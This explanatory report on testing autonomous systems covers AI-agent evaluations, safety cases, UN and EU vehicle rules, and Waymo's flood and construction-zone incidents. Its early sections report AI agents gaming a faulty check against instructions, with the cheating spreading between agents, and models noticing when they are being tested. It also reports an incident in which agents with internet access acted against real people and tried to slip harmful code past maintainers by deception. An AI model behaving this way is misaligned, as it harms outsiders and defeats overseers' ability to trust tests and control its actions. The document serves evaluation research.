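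One remedy is to make tests more realistic. AISI simulated a coding job at an AI company, and models considered whether they were being tested much less often in this simulation than in the standard software it was based on. AISI also ran tasks from its staff's real coding work in the simulation to find out whether models recognised a test from the task or from its surroundings. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in this kind of role for sabotage of safety research and found no confirmed cases. However, OpenAI warns that surroundings that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

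Comparing matched test and real cases, as OpenAI did, seems more dependable. But developers can't collect real cases of the disasters they most want to rule out, which is also a problem with paired trials for a robot simulator.

### Agents that see each other's work

A test of one agent can also miss what happens in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of visible checks, but one check required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Agents had instructions not to work around the checks and to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made its program pass anyway, for example by having it return the wrong answer for that one input.

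In most of the experiments, the agents all ran on the same OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. How often they cheated depended on what they had seen:

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

In the last row, the reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents that then saw a cheat still cheated. Vaid's main explanation for the copying is that agents treat the "accepted" label as permission. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents read one added line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But the label can't fully explain the copying, because in some experiments most agents copied cheats marked as rejected. Agents could also see in the record that this code had passed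 when every honest attempt had failed.

A 7% cheating rate in solo tests is therefore a poor predictor of how a team will behave. If 16 agents each have an independent 7% chance of cheating, there is a 69% chance that at least one will. Once the checks accept that agent's work and the others see it, most of them may cheat too. The rule of three assumes independent trials, so 256 clean runs by separate agents are much weaker evidence about a team of 256 agents that share their work than about agents working alone.

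Vaid also built networks of that size where each agent saw six neighbours' code without labels. After one planted agent cheated, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest did so 2% of the time. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating at 12%. In teams, however, warnings helped much less once the record had marked a cheat as accepted, and 82% of agents still cheated.

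The effect doesn't always occur. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty check in all 84 runs in which it saw a cheat that had been accepted. On a second problem in the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Similar behaviour has spread between agents in real incidents, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that the agents that found others' suggestions may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

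Vaid recommends letting agents see each other's graded work during tests. For the refund agent, the team could add a row to the table of conditions for a shared log in which another agent has approved a refund against the rules, and vary whether the log marks it as accepted.

### Keeping a stress test contained

People who test a robot arm near its limits put a dummy in the worker's place. Tests of software agents need an equivalent, because an agent with internet access can reach real people. In July 2026, AISI was testing how well seven models could carry out cyberattacks on a simulated network. To measure their full ability, it gave them open internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unapproved actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code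 into a real software project and to deceive its maintainers. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Nobody had told the agents to do this. AISI thinks they were looking for any way to complete a hard task, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible to complete as intended. The 8% rate reflects those conditions and isn't an estimate for ordinary use. AISI stopped the test within about an hour of noticing the problem, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and only general security monitoring detected it.

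AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose, but Anthropic found four incidents in which a configuration error had connected its models to the internet even though testers had told them they were in a simulation without access. In such cases, a model that correctly recognises a test may wrongly conclude that nothing in it is real.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes what AISI changed after pausing its riskiest cyber tests. Before resuming most of its work around the start of October, it restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and revised how it designs them. One drawback is that a model may more easily recognise a sealed environment as a test. AISI tries to keep the realism its tests need, but no longer relies on the model to stay within its task. The refund agent's testers can do the same by connecting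 it to a copy of the payment system that has no money in it.

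## From test results to a safety case and approval

A safety case is the argument that leads from test results to a decision about whether to put a system into service. The warehouse team has handover counts, force readings, fault logs and paired simulator runs, each covering one danger under one set of conditions, but the manager has to make a single decision about the whole robot.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

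*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The developer writes the safety case and has to explain why the evidence is enough, so test reports alone are not a safety case.

Engineers usually lay out a safety case as a tree. The top claim states how safe the system is in a particular setting. Smaller claims below it together imply the top claim, and an argument explains why. The smallest claims rest on evidence such as test results.

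The warehouse team's top claim might be: "In this warehouse, with software version 4.2, the robot makes at most one dangerous contact in 100,000 handovers." That allows ten dangerous contacts per million handovers. The team sorts handovers into three groups and divides the ten among them, using invented figures for how often each group occurs:

| Group | Share of handovers | Contacts allowed, per million handovers overall | Highest rate within the group | Main tests | Clean runs needed |
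|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 97.9% | 6 | 1 in 163,000 | random sample of ordinary handovers | 490,000 |
| Extreme conditions inside the ODD | 2% | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | heavy boxes, wet floor, poor light and crowds, in combination | 30,000 |
| Faults, and conditions past the ODD | 0.1% | 2 | 1 in 500 | fault injection, and runs that cross a limit | 1,500 |

Every handover belongs to exactly one group, so if each group stays within its allowance, the total can't exceed ten. The last column, calculated with the rule of three, adds up to about 520,000 clean runs. A single random sample would need only 300,000, but testing by group gives the team a limit for each group as well as for the total. The random sample would also include only about 300 faults, and the team would have to wait for them to happen.

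One robot working day and night would need more than four and a half years for the normal handovers alone. The team can shorten this with other evidence. Suppose a simple speed limiter, separate from the learned policy, keeps the arm slow, and force tests show that at most one contact in ten would still be dangerous. The allowed contact rate is then ten times higher, so 49,000 normal handovers without contact are enough. For robots at nuclear sites, *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) similarly recommends limiting the safety claims to the autonomous parts and building in proven technology.

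### Looking for what would defeat the case

Engineers call a reason to doubt a safety case a defeater. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) points out that finding defeaters is laborious and depends on analysts who may be prone to confirmation bias. For example, people who built a robot tend to notice evidence that it works more than evidence that it doesn't.

Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby introduced in 2021, is meant to counter this bias. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that people using the method actively search for defeaters and write counterclaims, or even a whole counter-case. The warehouse team could assign one engineer to argue that the robot is dangerous. That engineer would probably start with the exposure data, the simulator and the software version.

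The case assumes that 2% of handovers are in extreme conditions. If a leaking roof and a busy winter raise that to 10%, those handovers alone could use up the whole allowance of ten contacts per million, even though the robot hasn't changed. The team should count handovers in extreme conditions every month and decide in advance at what figure they would reopen the case.

Suppose that 25,000 of the 30,000 extreme runs were simulated, and paired trials later show that wet boxes slip in reality but not in the simulation. The team has to discard the simulated runs if slipping could affect their outcome. The 5,000 real runs support a limit of only about 1 in 1,700, which allows 12 contacts per million from the extreme group alone.

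The claim also specifies version 4.2 of the software. Each time the robot starts, it can check its installed software against a stored fingerprint and run only if they match. If the team retrains the policy, the handover counts no longer apply, but the force tests still do if the speed limiter and arm are unchanged. A well-organised case shows which tests to repeat after such a change. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that engineers increasingly treat these cases as "live" models that change with the system, especially for autonomous machines.

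### UL 4600 and the York methods

UL 4600 is an American standard for judging the safety of autonomous products, mainly vehicles. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes it as goal-based, meaning it requires a safety case but leaves the design process and the technology to the manufacturer. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024) points out that the standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety.

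According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), UL 4600 counts a vehicle as safe if its remaining risk is acceptable "as defined by the safety case". The people who write the case therefore decide what "safe" means. The standard includes long lists of prompts to help them consider less obvious dangers, including unusual features of the operational design domain (ODD). These prompts make the writers less likely to overlook snow or a parade, but they can still give weak answers.

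The standard also strongly recommends adding up the risks of the whole vehicle. If the warehouse team accepted 50 separate hazards, each causing one dangerous contact per million handovers, every hazard would look small, but together they would cause 50 per million, five times the robot's target.

Researchers at the University of York have published two complementary methods. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers a trained component, and SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments) covers the whole system, including what it does when it leaves its intended conditions. AMLAS has six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and the part of the argument it supports.

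The warehouse robot's person detector shows why the order matters. Its scope is to see people in time for the base to stop. At ten images a second, missing a person in one image hardly matters, but if the detector misses five in a row, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 75 cm. The requirement should limit consecutive misses, because average accuracy doesn't show them. The team then has to show that its data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, with enough images of crouching people and dim light. After training, it verifies the detector on images that the developers haven't used. Finally, it checks the detector on the robot's own camera and computer.

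In its guidance on testing automated driving, the University of York advises that testers must validate a simulation's fidelity before using it to justify less real-world testing. Even then, it expects that some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary, because simulation is better at checking the response to known dangers than at finding unknown ones.

### The UN rules of June 2026

UL 4600 and the York methods are guidance unless a regulator or customer requires them. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two matching sets of rules that make the safety case central to approving vehicles that perform the whole driving task within an ODD.

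Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists the EU, Japan and South Korea among the places that use this system. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether and how to put it into law. Under the United Nations notice of 30 July, Regulation No. 185 cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027.

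Both require a vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They describe good driving in words rather than numerical limits. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the draft technical regulation: "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". When a crash is unavoidable, the system must aim to make it less severe.

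#### Situations and coverage

*UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a post by Foretellix, which sells testing software, quotes Regulation No. 185 paragraph by paragraph. Like the EU's rules, the regulation divides situations into nominal, critical and failure. A critical situation needs prompt action to avoid or soften a crash, and in a failure situation a fault compromises the system's ability to drive. The manufacturer must explain how it finds scenarios of all three kinds, using recorded data, expert knowledge and random generation. Some scenarios must require a fallback.

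The manufacturer also has to set metrics and targets for "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries". An annex allows the manufacturer to measure coverage both by the scenarios it sets up and by the behaviour the vehicle shows. These two measures can differ. For example, if a tester sends a dummy into the road but the car has already slowed down for another reason, the test covers the scenario without showing that the car can brake hard.

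Foretellix adds that miles driven don't count as evidence under the regulation. But none of the paragraphs it quotes excludes them, and road trials are one of the three kinds of test the regulation expects. Foretellix sells tools for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in the stricter reading.

#### Tests, tools and audits

Assessors judge simulation, track and road tests together, so a manufacturer can fill a gap in one with results from another. The simulation tools must be credible, and the authority must be able to see their limits. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an amendment that delegates considered two weeks before the vote. It would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools, so a manufacturer that knew its simulator couldn't reproduce lens glare would have to disclose that limitation.

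Authorities can't repeat millions of simulated runs, so they also examine the organisation that ran them. A manufacturer must have a safety management system, meaning procedures and responsibilities for controlling safety from development until after the vehicles are in use. According to Sidley, the draft requires periodic independent audits, both internal and external. An audit can establish that engineers investigate failed tests and that nobody can release software without approval, but not that the software drives well.

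The authority may then run its own confirmatory tests. Under guidance that the European Commission proposed in April, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, assessors can choose scenarios based on the system's description and the claims in the safety case. The tests can be virtual and take place inside, at the boundary of, or outside the ODD.

Such tests are better at exposing bad evidence than at measuring safety. Suppose an authority reruns 20 randomly chosen scenarios. If the manufacturer's reported results are wrong in one scenario in ten, there is an 88% chance that at least one rerun will reveal an error. But if the car crashes in one critical situation in 1,000, there is only a 2% chance that the 20 reruns will include a crash.

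#### Monitoring in service

After approval, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles, investigate safety-related events and report them. Vehicles need a data recorder for this. Regulators can also watch for near misses, which are more common than crashes.

A European Commission paper from October, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, tested possible warning signs on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead had an AUC of 0.883 for telling crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision had an AUC of 0.832, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. But the dataset records human drivers, and a driverless car that keeps generous gaps may crash for reasons neither measure detects.

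#### What the rules leave open

Delegates plan to vote on a guidance document in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). That is probably about two months after Regulation No. 185 takes effect, so the first assessors may have to work from drafts.

The drafts leave a lot to the manufacturer. One proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let each company explain how it applies the "competent and careful" driver standard, without presuming that any approach is better. The choice could greatly change how much testing is needed. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles without a death is the distance needed to show that a system matches the average driver, and that average includes drunk and reckless drivers. If careful drivers had half as many fatal crashes per mile, the figure would be 550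 million.

Under another proposal, manufacturers would justify how many scenarios they chose, but GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) reports that the drafters removed references to statistical methods for judging sample size. This seems a mistake because, even if there is no single right number of tests, a manufacturer can always state what failure rate its tests rule out, and with what confidence. Without that figure, an assessor can't easily judge how much stronger the evidence from 300,000 clean runs is than the evidence from 300.

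Governments have already found other problems. In October, the UK listed requirements in the regulation that had no matching assessment, and assessments that had no matching requirement. Japan suggested considering special requirements for end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding how to drive. These systems' decisions are hard to inspect or reproduce.

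The Netherlands proposed a management system for AI under which authorities would not have to re-approve each updated model. This would make updates much quicker, but even with good procedures, the tests would still need to be repeated after retraining.

### What the EU and other governments add

The EU has had its own rules for approving driverless vehicles since 2022. They limit each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), in force since 24 March, makes unlimited registrations possible for one use, automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself and later returns to its driver.

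For this use, the Commission added a list of test scenarios, which the UN rules mostly avoid. The car may drive no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path. In one test, it must stop for a small object in up to eight places, such as behind a curve, in the centre of a parking space and at the top of a ramp. In another, an object crosses in front of the moving car. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can require additional scenarios.

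Even these tests depend on the manufacturer, which decides which scenarios are relevant to its ODD and specifies the "smallest relevant object". The regulation defines this as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, so a system that misses small children could in principle be tested with a larger dummy unless the authority noticed and refused.

China is also writing more detailed rules. Its mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Sidley says the government almost certainly won't turn the UN text into American regulations.

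The warehouse robot falls under different EU laws, including the Machinery Regulation of 2023, which is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It requires the manufacturer to assess the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse, design the machine to reduce them, and keep a technical file that includes test results. It doesn't list test scenarios, and robot makers rely on standards such as ISO 10218 for the details. If a safety function depends on machine learning with "self-evolving" behaviour, an outside body has to assess it. That could include a brake-triggering person detector trained with machine learning, although it's debatable whether the term covers a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory.

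The AI Act of 2024 adds a more specific testing duty for high-risk systems, a category that can include AI used as a safety component of a machine. The maker must set metrics and probability thresholds in advance, then test the system against them before selling it. The warehouse team did something similar when it chose a threshold of one contact in 100,000 before the trials began. As passed, the Act applied this duty to AI in such products from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028 at the latest.

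### Pass marks or arguments?

With fixed tests, two laboratories can run the same test and compare results, a small company knows what it has to achieve, and a regulator can defend its decision in court. American law requires federal vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, and the UN rules for driver assistance, where a person remains responsible, also specify physical tests.

Supporters of fixed tests worry that a manufacturer with a flexible safety case will choose the evidence that makes it look good. For example, with the warehouse robot's eight factors at four levels each, the same 22 runs can cover 100% of the pairs of levels but only 0.03% of the full combinations. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the first will be much more impressed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* acknowledges the criticism that safety cases can give false assurance, because an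 adequate one is very hard to write or to review effectively.

Independent assessors, searches for defeaters and confirmatory tests offer only partial protection against selective argument in a safety case. The company usually has far more data and engineers than the assessor, and the engineer who writes the counter-case often works for the company. Confirmatory tests will reveal widespread exaggeration, but a rare danger that the company left out may appear only in service.

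A strong objection to fixed tests is that developers can train for them. Robot policies that scored above 90% on LIBERO sometimes failed completely when testers moved the objects. A carmaker could likewise train its parking system on the eight listed positions. There is also little agreement about what a fixed test for city driving should contain. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes the research as fragmented, with no unified approach to validation, so a regulator who wrote a complete test today would largely be guessing at what to include.

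A regulator can make it harder to train a system for the test by choosing positions at random on the day, but this makes scores less comparable. If two parking systems each succeed in 90% of all possible scenes and each gets 20 random ones, their scores could easily differ by ten percentage points through luck alone. Using more scenes would reduce the difference. Giving both systems the same secret scenes would remove the part caused by one system getting easier scenes, but developers could train for those scenes if they leaked.

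The better choice depends on how many different situations a system can encounter. A short list of tests can include most of the obvious dangers in a garage with a speed limit of 30 km/h, but not in a city, where there are too many situations. The better choice can also differ between parts of one robot. A fixed force limit suits the warehouse arm because a hard blow hurts regardless of its cause, but no short list of handovers can represent everything that workers will do.

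A regulator could require a safety case to include fixed tests. It could also require every manufacturer to report a few common measures, such as the upper limit on the failure rate implied by its failure-free runs and the share of paired trials in which simulated and real results did not match. Assessors could then compare these figures, and manufacturers could still choose their own methods and arguments.

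## What operation reveals: driverless taxis in floods and road works

A safety case covers only the conditions that someone thought to include. Driverless taxi companies therefore release their cars in stages, hoping that any condition they missed will turn up while few cars are on the road and a person can still take the wheel. Waymo, the leading American operator, has gone through these stages in about a dozen cities. In 2026, it moved some of its cars back to earlier stages because of floods and road works.

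### The stages and what opens them

At first a trained driver sits behind the wheel and takes over when necessary. Next, the car drives with nobody at the wheel, either empty or carrying staff. The company then offers public rides in a small area, and later adds districts, faster roads and worse weather.

California has written part of this sequence into law. Under the rules announced in the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) release *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test a car for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and 50,000 without one. It must also write a safety case before it can apply to the DMV for commercial deployment. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) oversees passenger safety. After the DMV approved Waymo's plans to serve a larger area and use a new model of taxi,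 CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the company's updated passenger safety plan.

The 50,000-mile requirement is a weak test of safety. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles, according to the company's published figures. A car that crashed five times as often would still have a 39% chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash, so most of the justification for removing the safety driver has to come from the safety case. The supervised miles are more useful for finding problems, because safety drivers take over far more often than cars crash. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) reports on these takeovers and says test cars in the state covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025.

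A company can also move back a stage. Waymo opened in San Antonio in February 2026 with a service area of 60 square miles. It stopped carrying riders there after two floods in April and ran the cars without riders before reopening.

### Adding snow

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes how the company is extending its tests to winter conditions. Its engineers classified snow by whether it was falling (from a light dusting to a whiteout), on the road (as slush or ice, for example) or piled up beside it. They drove tens of thousands of miles in places like Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. The software learned to distinguish snow, slush, ice and bare road, and to adjust the car's speed and braking when the tyres have less grip. On closed courses, the engineers made cars lose traction on ice. They used simulation for rare events, such as the heavy snow that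 fell on New Orleans in early 2025. The last step is to set rules for the local conditions in which the cars may run.

This is a sensible order of work, but Waymo's account gives no pass marks or failure rates. Even 90,000 miles in snow without a serious mistake would show only, by the rule of three, that such mistakes happen at most once in 30,000 miles. If a tenth of those miles were on ice, the limit for ice alone would be once in 3,000 miles. Simulation can add many more miles, but simulators often get contact such as grip on ice wrong.

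Waymo launched in Denver in September 2026 and was still testing in snow in late November, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). The company can start a service before its cars are ready for winter if it keeps them parked when snow is forecast, but safety then depends partly on the forecast.

### What the car did in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio, and the water swept it into Salado Creek. Another empty car had got stuck in floodwater there earlier that month, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026).

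Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. It would have passed a test of whether it could detect floodwater, because the fault was in how it responded.

Waymo's software could already recognise a flooded lane that might be impassable, so the envelope covered flooding at least partly. Waymo said the problem was specific to higher-speed roads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid* (2026). This suggests that the cars behaved better on slow streets, and that the failure needed both deep water and a fast road. The recall report leaves the space for the cause blank, but one guess is that the engineers had made the car less likely to stop in fast traffic, where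 someone might hit it from behind. Pairwise testing is designed to find failures that depend on two conditions together, so Waymo had probably tested this combination too lightly.

Waymo's cars had also had little experience with southern flash floods. Up to June 2026, they drove 271 million miles without a human driver in the five areas Waymo reports on, and 89% of those miles were in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area.

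### Why cars drove into water again

The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and all of them received an interim remedy on the day of the accident. Waymo tightened its weather rules and changed the cars' maps to keep them away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. The recall report lists no change in what a car does when it meets water. Waymo left that for a final remedy, which it was still developing. Some news reports nevertheless called the interim remedy a software update.

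On 20 May, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road in Atlanta and stayed there for about an hour. Waymo said the rain fell so fast that roads were flooding before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood notice (Quartz, 2026). The company uses those notices, among other signals, to prepare its cars for bad weather. The remedy therefore depended on knowing about the water in advance. Once the car was on the flooded road, its only protection was presumably the same software that had slowed a car in San Antonio but kept driving.

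Another Waymo in Atlanta that day drove a journalist through flooded streets several times before leaving her stranded, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Waymo paused its service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities, in some cases only because of the forecast. It also promised further safeguards, including another restriction on where its cars drive, which would keep them out of areas where flash floods could occur.

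On 18 November, 2.31 inches of rain fell on San Francisco's city centre, almost as much as in an average November. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, but at least five got stuck. Staff needed half an hour to remotely move one that had a passenger inside.

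Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded* (2026) describes cars that blocked intersections, apparently because they could not or would not drive through water. If they were keeping out of the water, they at least avoided the mistake made in San Antonio, but a stopped car can block a street that an ambulance needs. A flood test should therefore record where the car stops as well as whether it stops.

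### Thirteen cars on three days

Road works are a normal condition on American freeways, so testing should have covered them. Waymo began driverless freeway rides in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cars that entered construction zones the following spring. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

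The report gives two explanations, one or both of which could apply to a given car. The software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or it may have given too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. In the second case, a test with cones alone would have missed the problem, because the car also needed something else to avoid. Construction zones therefore also seem to have been tested too lightly.

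The cars' failures were also far from independent. Waymo's cars run the same software, so a closure that confuses one will probably confuse others, whereas a human driver who misreads a sign has little effect on the next driver. Counting the three days with failures, rather than the 13 cars, may therefore give a better estimate of how often the software meets a closure it can't handle.

Waymo took its cars off freeways in May and decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles. This time the remedy changed the software so that cars recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority, and slowed down when they might be in one. Freeway driving resumed from 25 June.

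On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety".

Even a perfect record over the summer would have been weak evidence that the fix had worked. The recall report lists three bad days in about six months of freeway service, or one every two months. If the fix had done nothing and bad days came at random at the same rate, the chance of having none from 25 June to 5 November would still have been about 11%.

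*Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that after the ban, Waymo stopped freeway rides in every city but continued testing with specialists behind the wheel. The company is back at the first stage of testing on freeways. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026), the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV could ask Waymo to show that the cars can handle several hundred new closures like those on real freeways without a failure, because software corrected for the 13 old cases may still fail at the next one.

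### When every car asks for help at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes send staff a request to confirm their choice before moving. So many requests arrived at once that they piled up, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reports that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections.

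A backlog like this can appear suddenly. Suppose ten staff can each answer one request a minute. If eight requests arrive each minute, hardly any cars wait long. If 14 arrive, the backlog grows by four every minute, so after half an hour 120 cars are waiting and a new request takes 12 minutes to reach a member of staff.

Dark traffic lights were within the cars' operating envelope, and each car could usually handle one. Waymo's procedure had worked in smaller power cuts, but it hadn't been tested with hundreds of cars meeting dark lights at the same time. Testing one car at more intersections wouldn't have revealed the problem, and neither would the early stages of a release, which deliberately use few cars. Simulating the whole fleet, including the staff who answer the cars' requests, might have. The passengers' support line needs the same kind of test. Fortune (2025) describes a rider who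 gave up on it after about three minutes because so many others were calling, and walked home.

Waymo's solution was to tell its cars when there is a power cut, so that they can cross more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it may also remove a human check from some crossings. The 7,000 crossings are only partial evidence that the cars can do without that check, since staff had confirmed some of them. California's new rules also require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. A test on a quiet day won't show whether a company can do this during a power cut.

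### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo's published comparison covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026. The table gives crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
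| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo takes its crash data from reports it must file with NHTSA, so other researchers can check the data. The figures for human drivers come from police records for ordinary streets in the same cities. Waymo adjusts them for the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the figure for all injuries because people don't report every crash.

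Waymo's measured safety advantage depends heavily on the human crash rate used for comparison. Its injury crash rate is 90% below the human rate in San Francisco and 65% below it in Los Angeles. Waymo's own rates in the two cities are fairly similar (0.67 and 0.86), so most of the difference comes from the human rate, which is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles.

The Verge reports several objections from a road safety group. One is that some of the cars are empty, so they have fewer people inside to injure. Waymo replies that an empty car can still injure people outside it, and that this effect is unlikely to explain the whole reduction. The group also says that Waymo has driven only a tiny fraction of the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drive in a year. That objection is weak, because the strength of the evidence depends on how many crashes would be expected over the distance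 Waymo has driven. Human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes over that distance, and Waymo had three. Even if Waymo's cars averaged nine over that distance, they would have three or fewer only about 2% of the time.

Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object, with more reason, that the data come only from urban roads that Waymo has mapped. The figures for human drivers also leave out freeways, so the comparison provides little evidence about the roads where the cars entered construction zones.

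Deaths are harder to assess. Waymo has nearly reached the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that figure applies only if those miles include no deaths, and Waymo's table combines deaths with serious injuries.

### Why the average hides the floods

The accident in Salado Creek didn't add to the injury figures because the car was empty. Neither did the construction-zone incidents on Route 101, which Waymo says caused no injuries or collisions. Crash comparisons don't measure how close a car came to crashing in incidents like these.

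Even a disaster would hardly change the average. If the car in San Antonio had been carrying a family and they had drowned, Waymo would have had four serious crashes instead of three, and the reduction would have fallen from 95% to 93%. The comparison would still be correct, and useful to someone choosing between a Waymo and their own car in dry weather, but an official deciding whether the cars should run during a storm needs the failure rate in storms.

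Parking the taxis in bad weather can also make their average crash rate look better. If human drivers keep driving through storms while the taxis stay in their depots, the human figures include dangerous hours that Waymo's don't, unless someone adjusts for this. But avoiding bad weather can't explain most of the difference. Weather contributes to about 21% of American crashes, according to a government estimate cited by Waymo (2019), so avoiding all of it would reduce the crash rate by about a fifth at most, far less than 82% or 95%.

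### Staying off the road

Restricting when and where a car drives is a legitimate way to make it safer, and every ODD does this. On 23 November 2026, Waymo paused its Bay Area service at 4 a.m., ahead of a forecast storm. "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," the company wrote. This was better than its response on 18 November, when it stopped the service after 11 a.m., by which time cars were already stuck.

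The DMV can also impose limits on speed, location, weather and the number of cars. Local emergency officials can close off an area, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. These powers can reduce risk immediately, whereas the software fix for construction zones took about a month and evidently didn't work well enough.

A restriction also has drawbacks. It takes taxis away when walking is unpleasant, and some would-be passengers will drive themselves through the storm. Parked cars also collect no data on floods, so a company that wants to lift the restriction has to get its evidence from closed courses, simulation and supervised driving.

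A restriction also needs testing, because it can fail like any other safety function. A company could check its weather rule against records of past storms. Suppose a car needs 40 minutes to finish its trip and park somewhere safe, and in three of a city's last 20 floods the first street was under water less than 40 minutes after the warning. The rule would have been too late in 15% of the floods. In such storms some cars will still be out when the streets flood, so they need to recognise deep water, stop before they reach it and leave room for an ambulance to pass.
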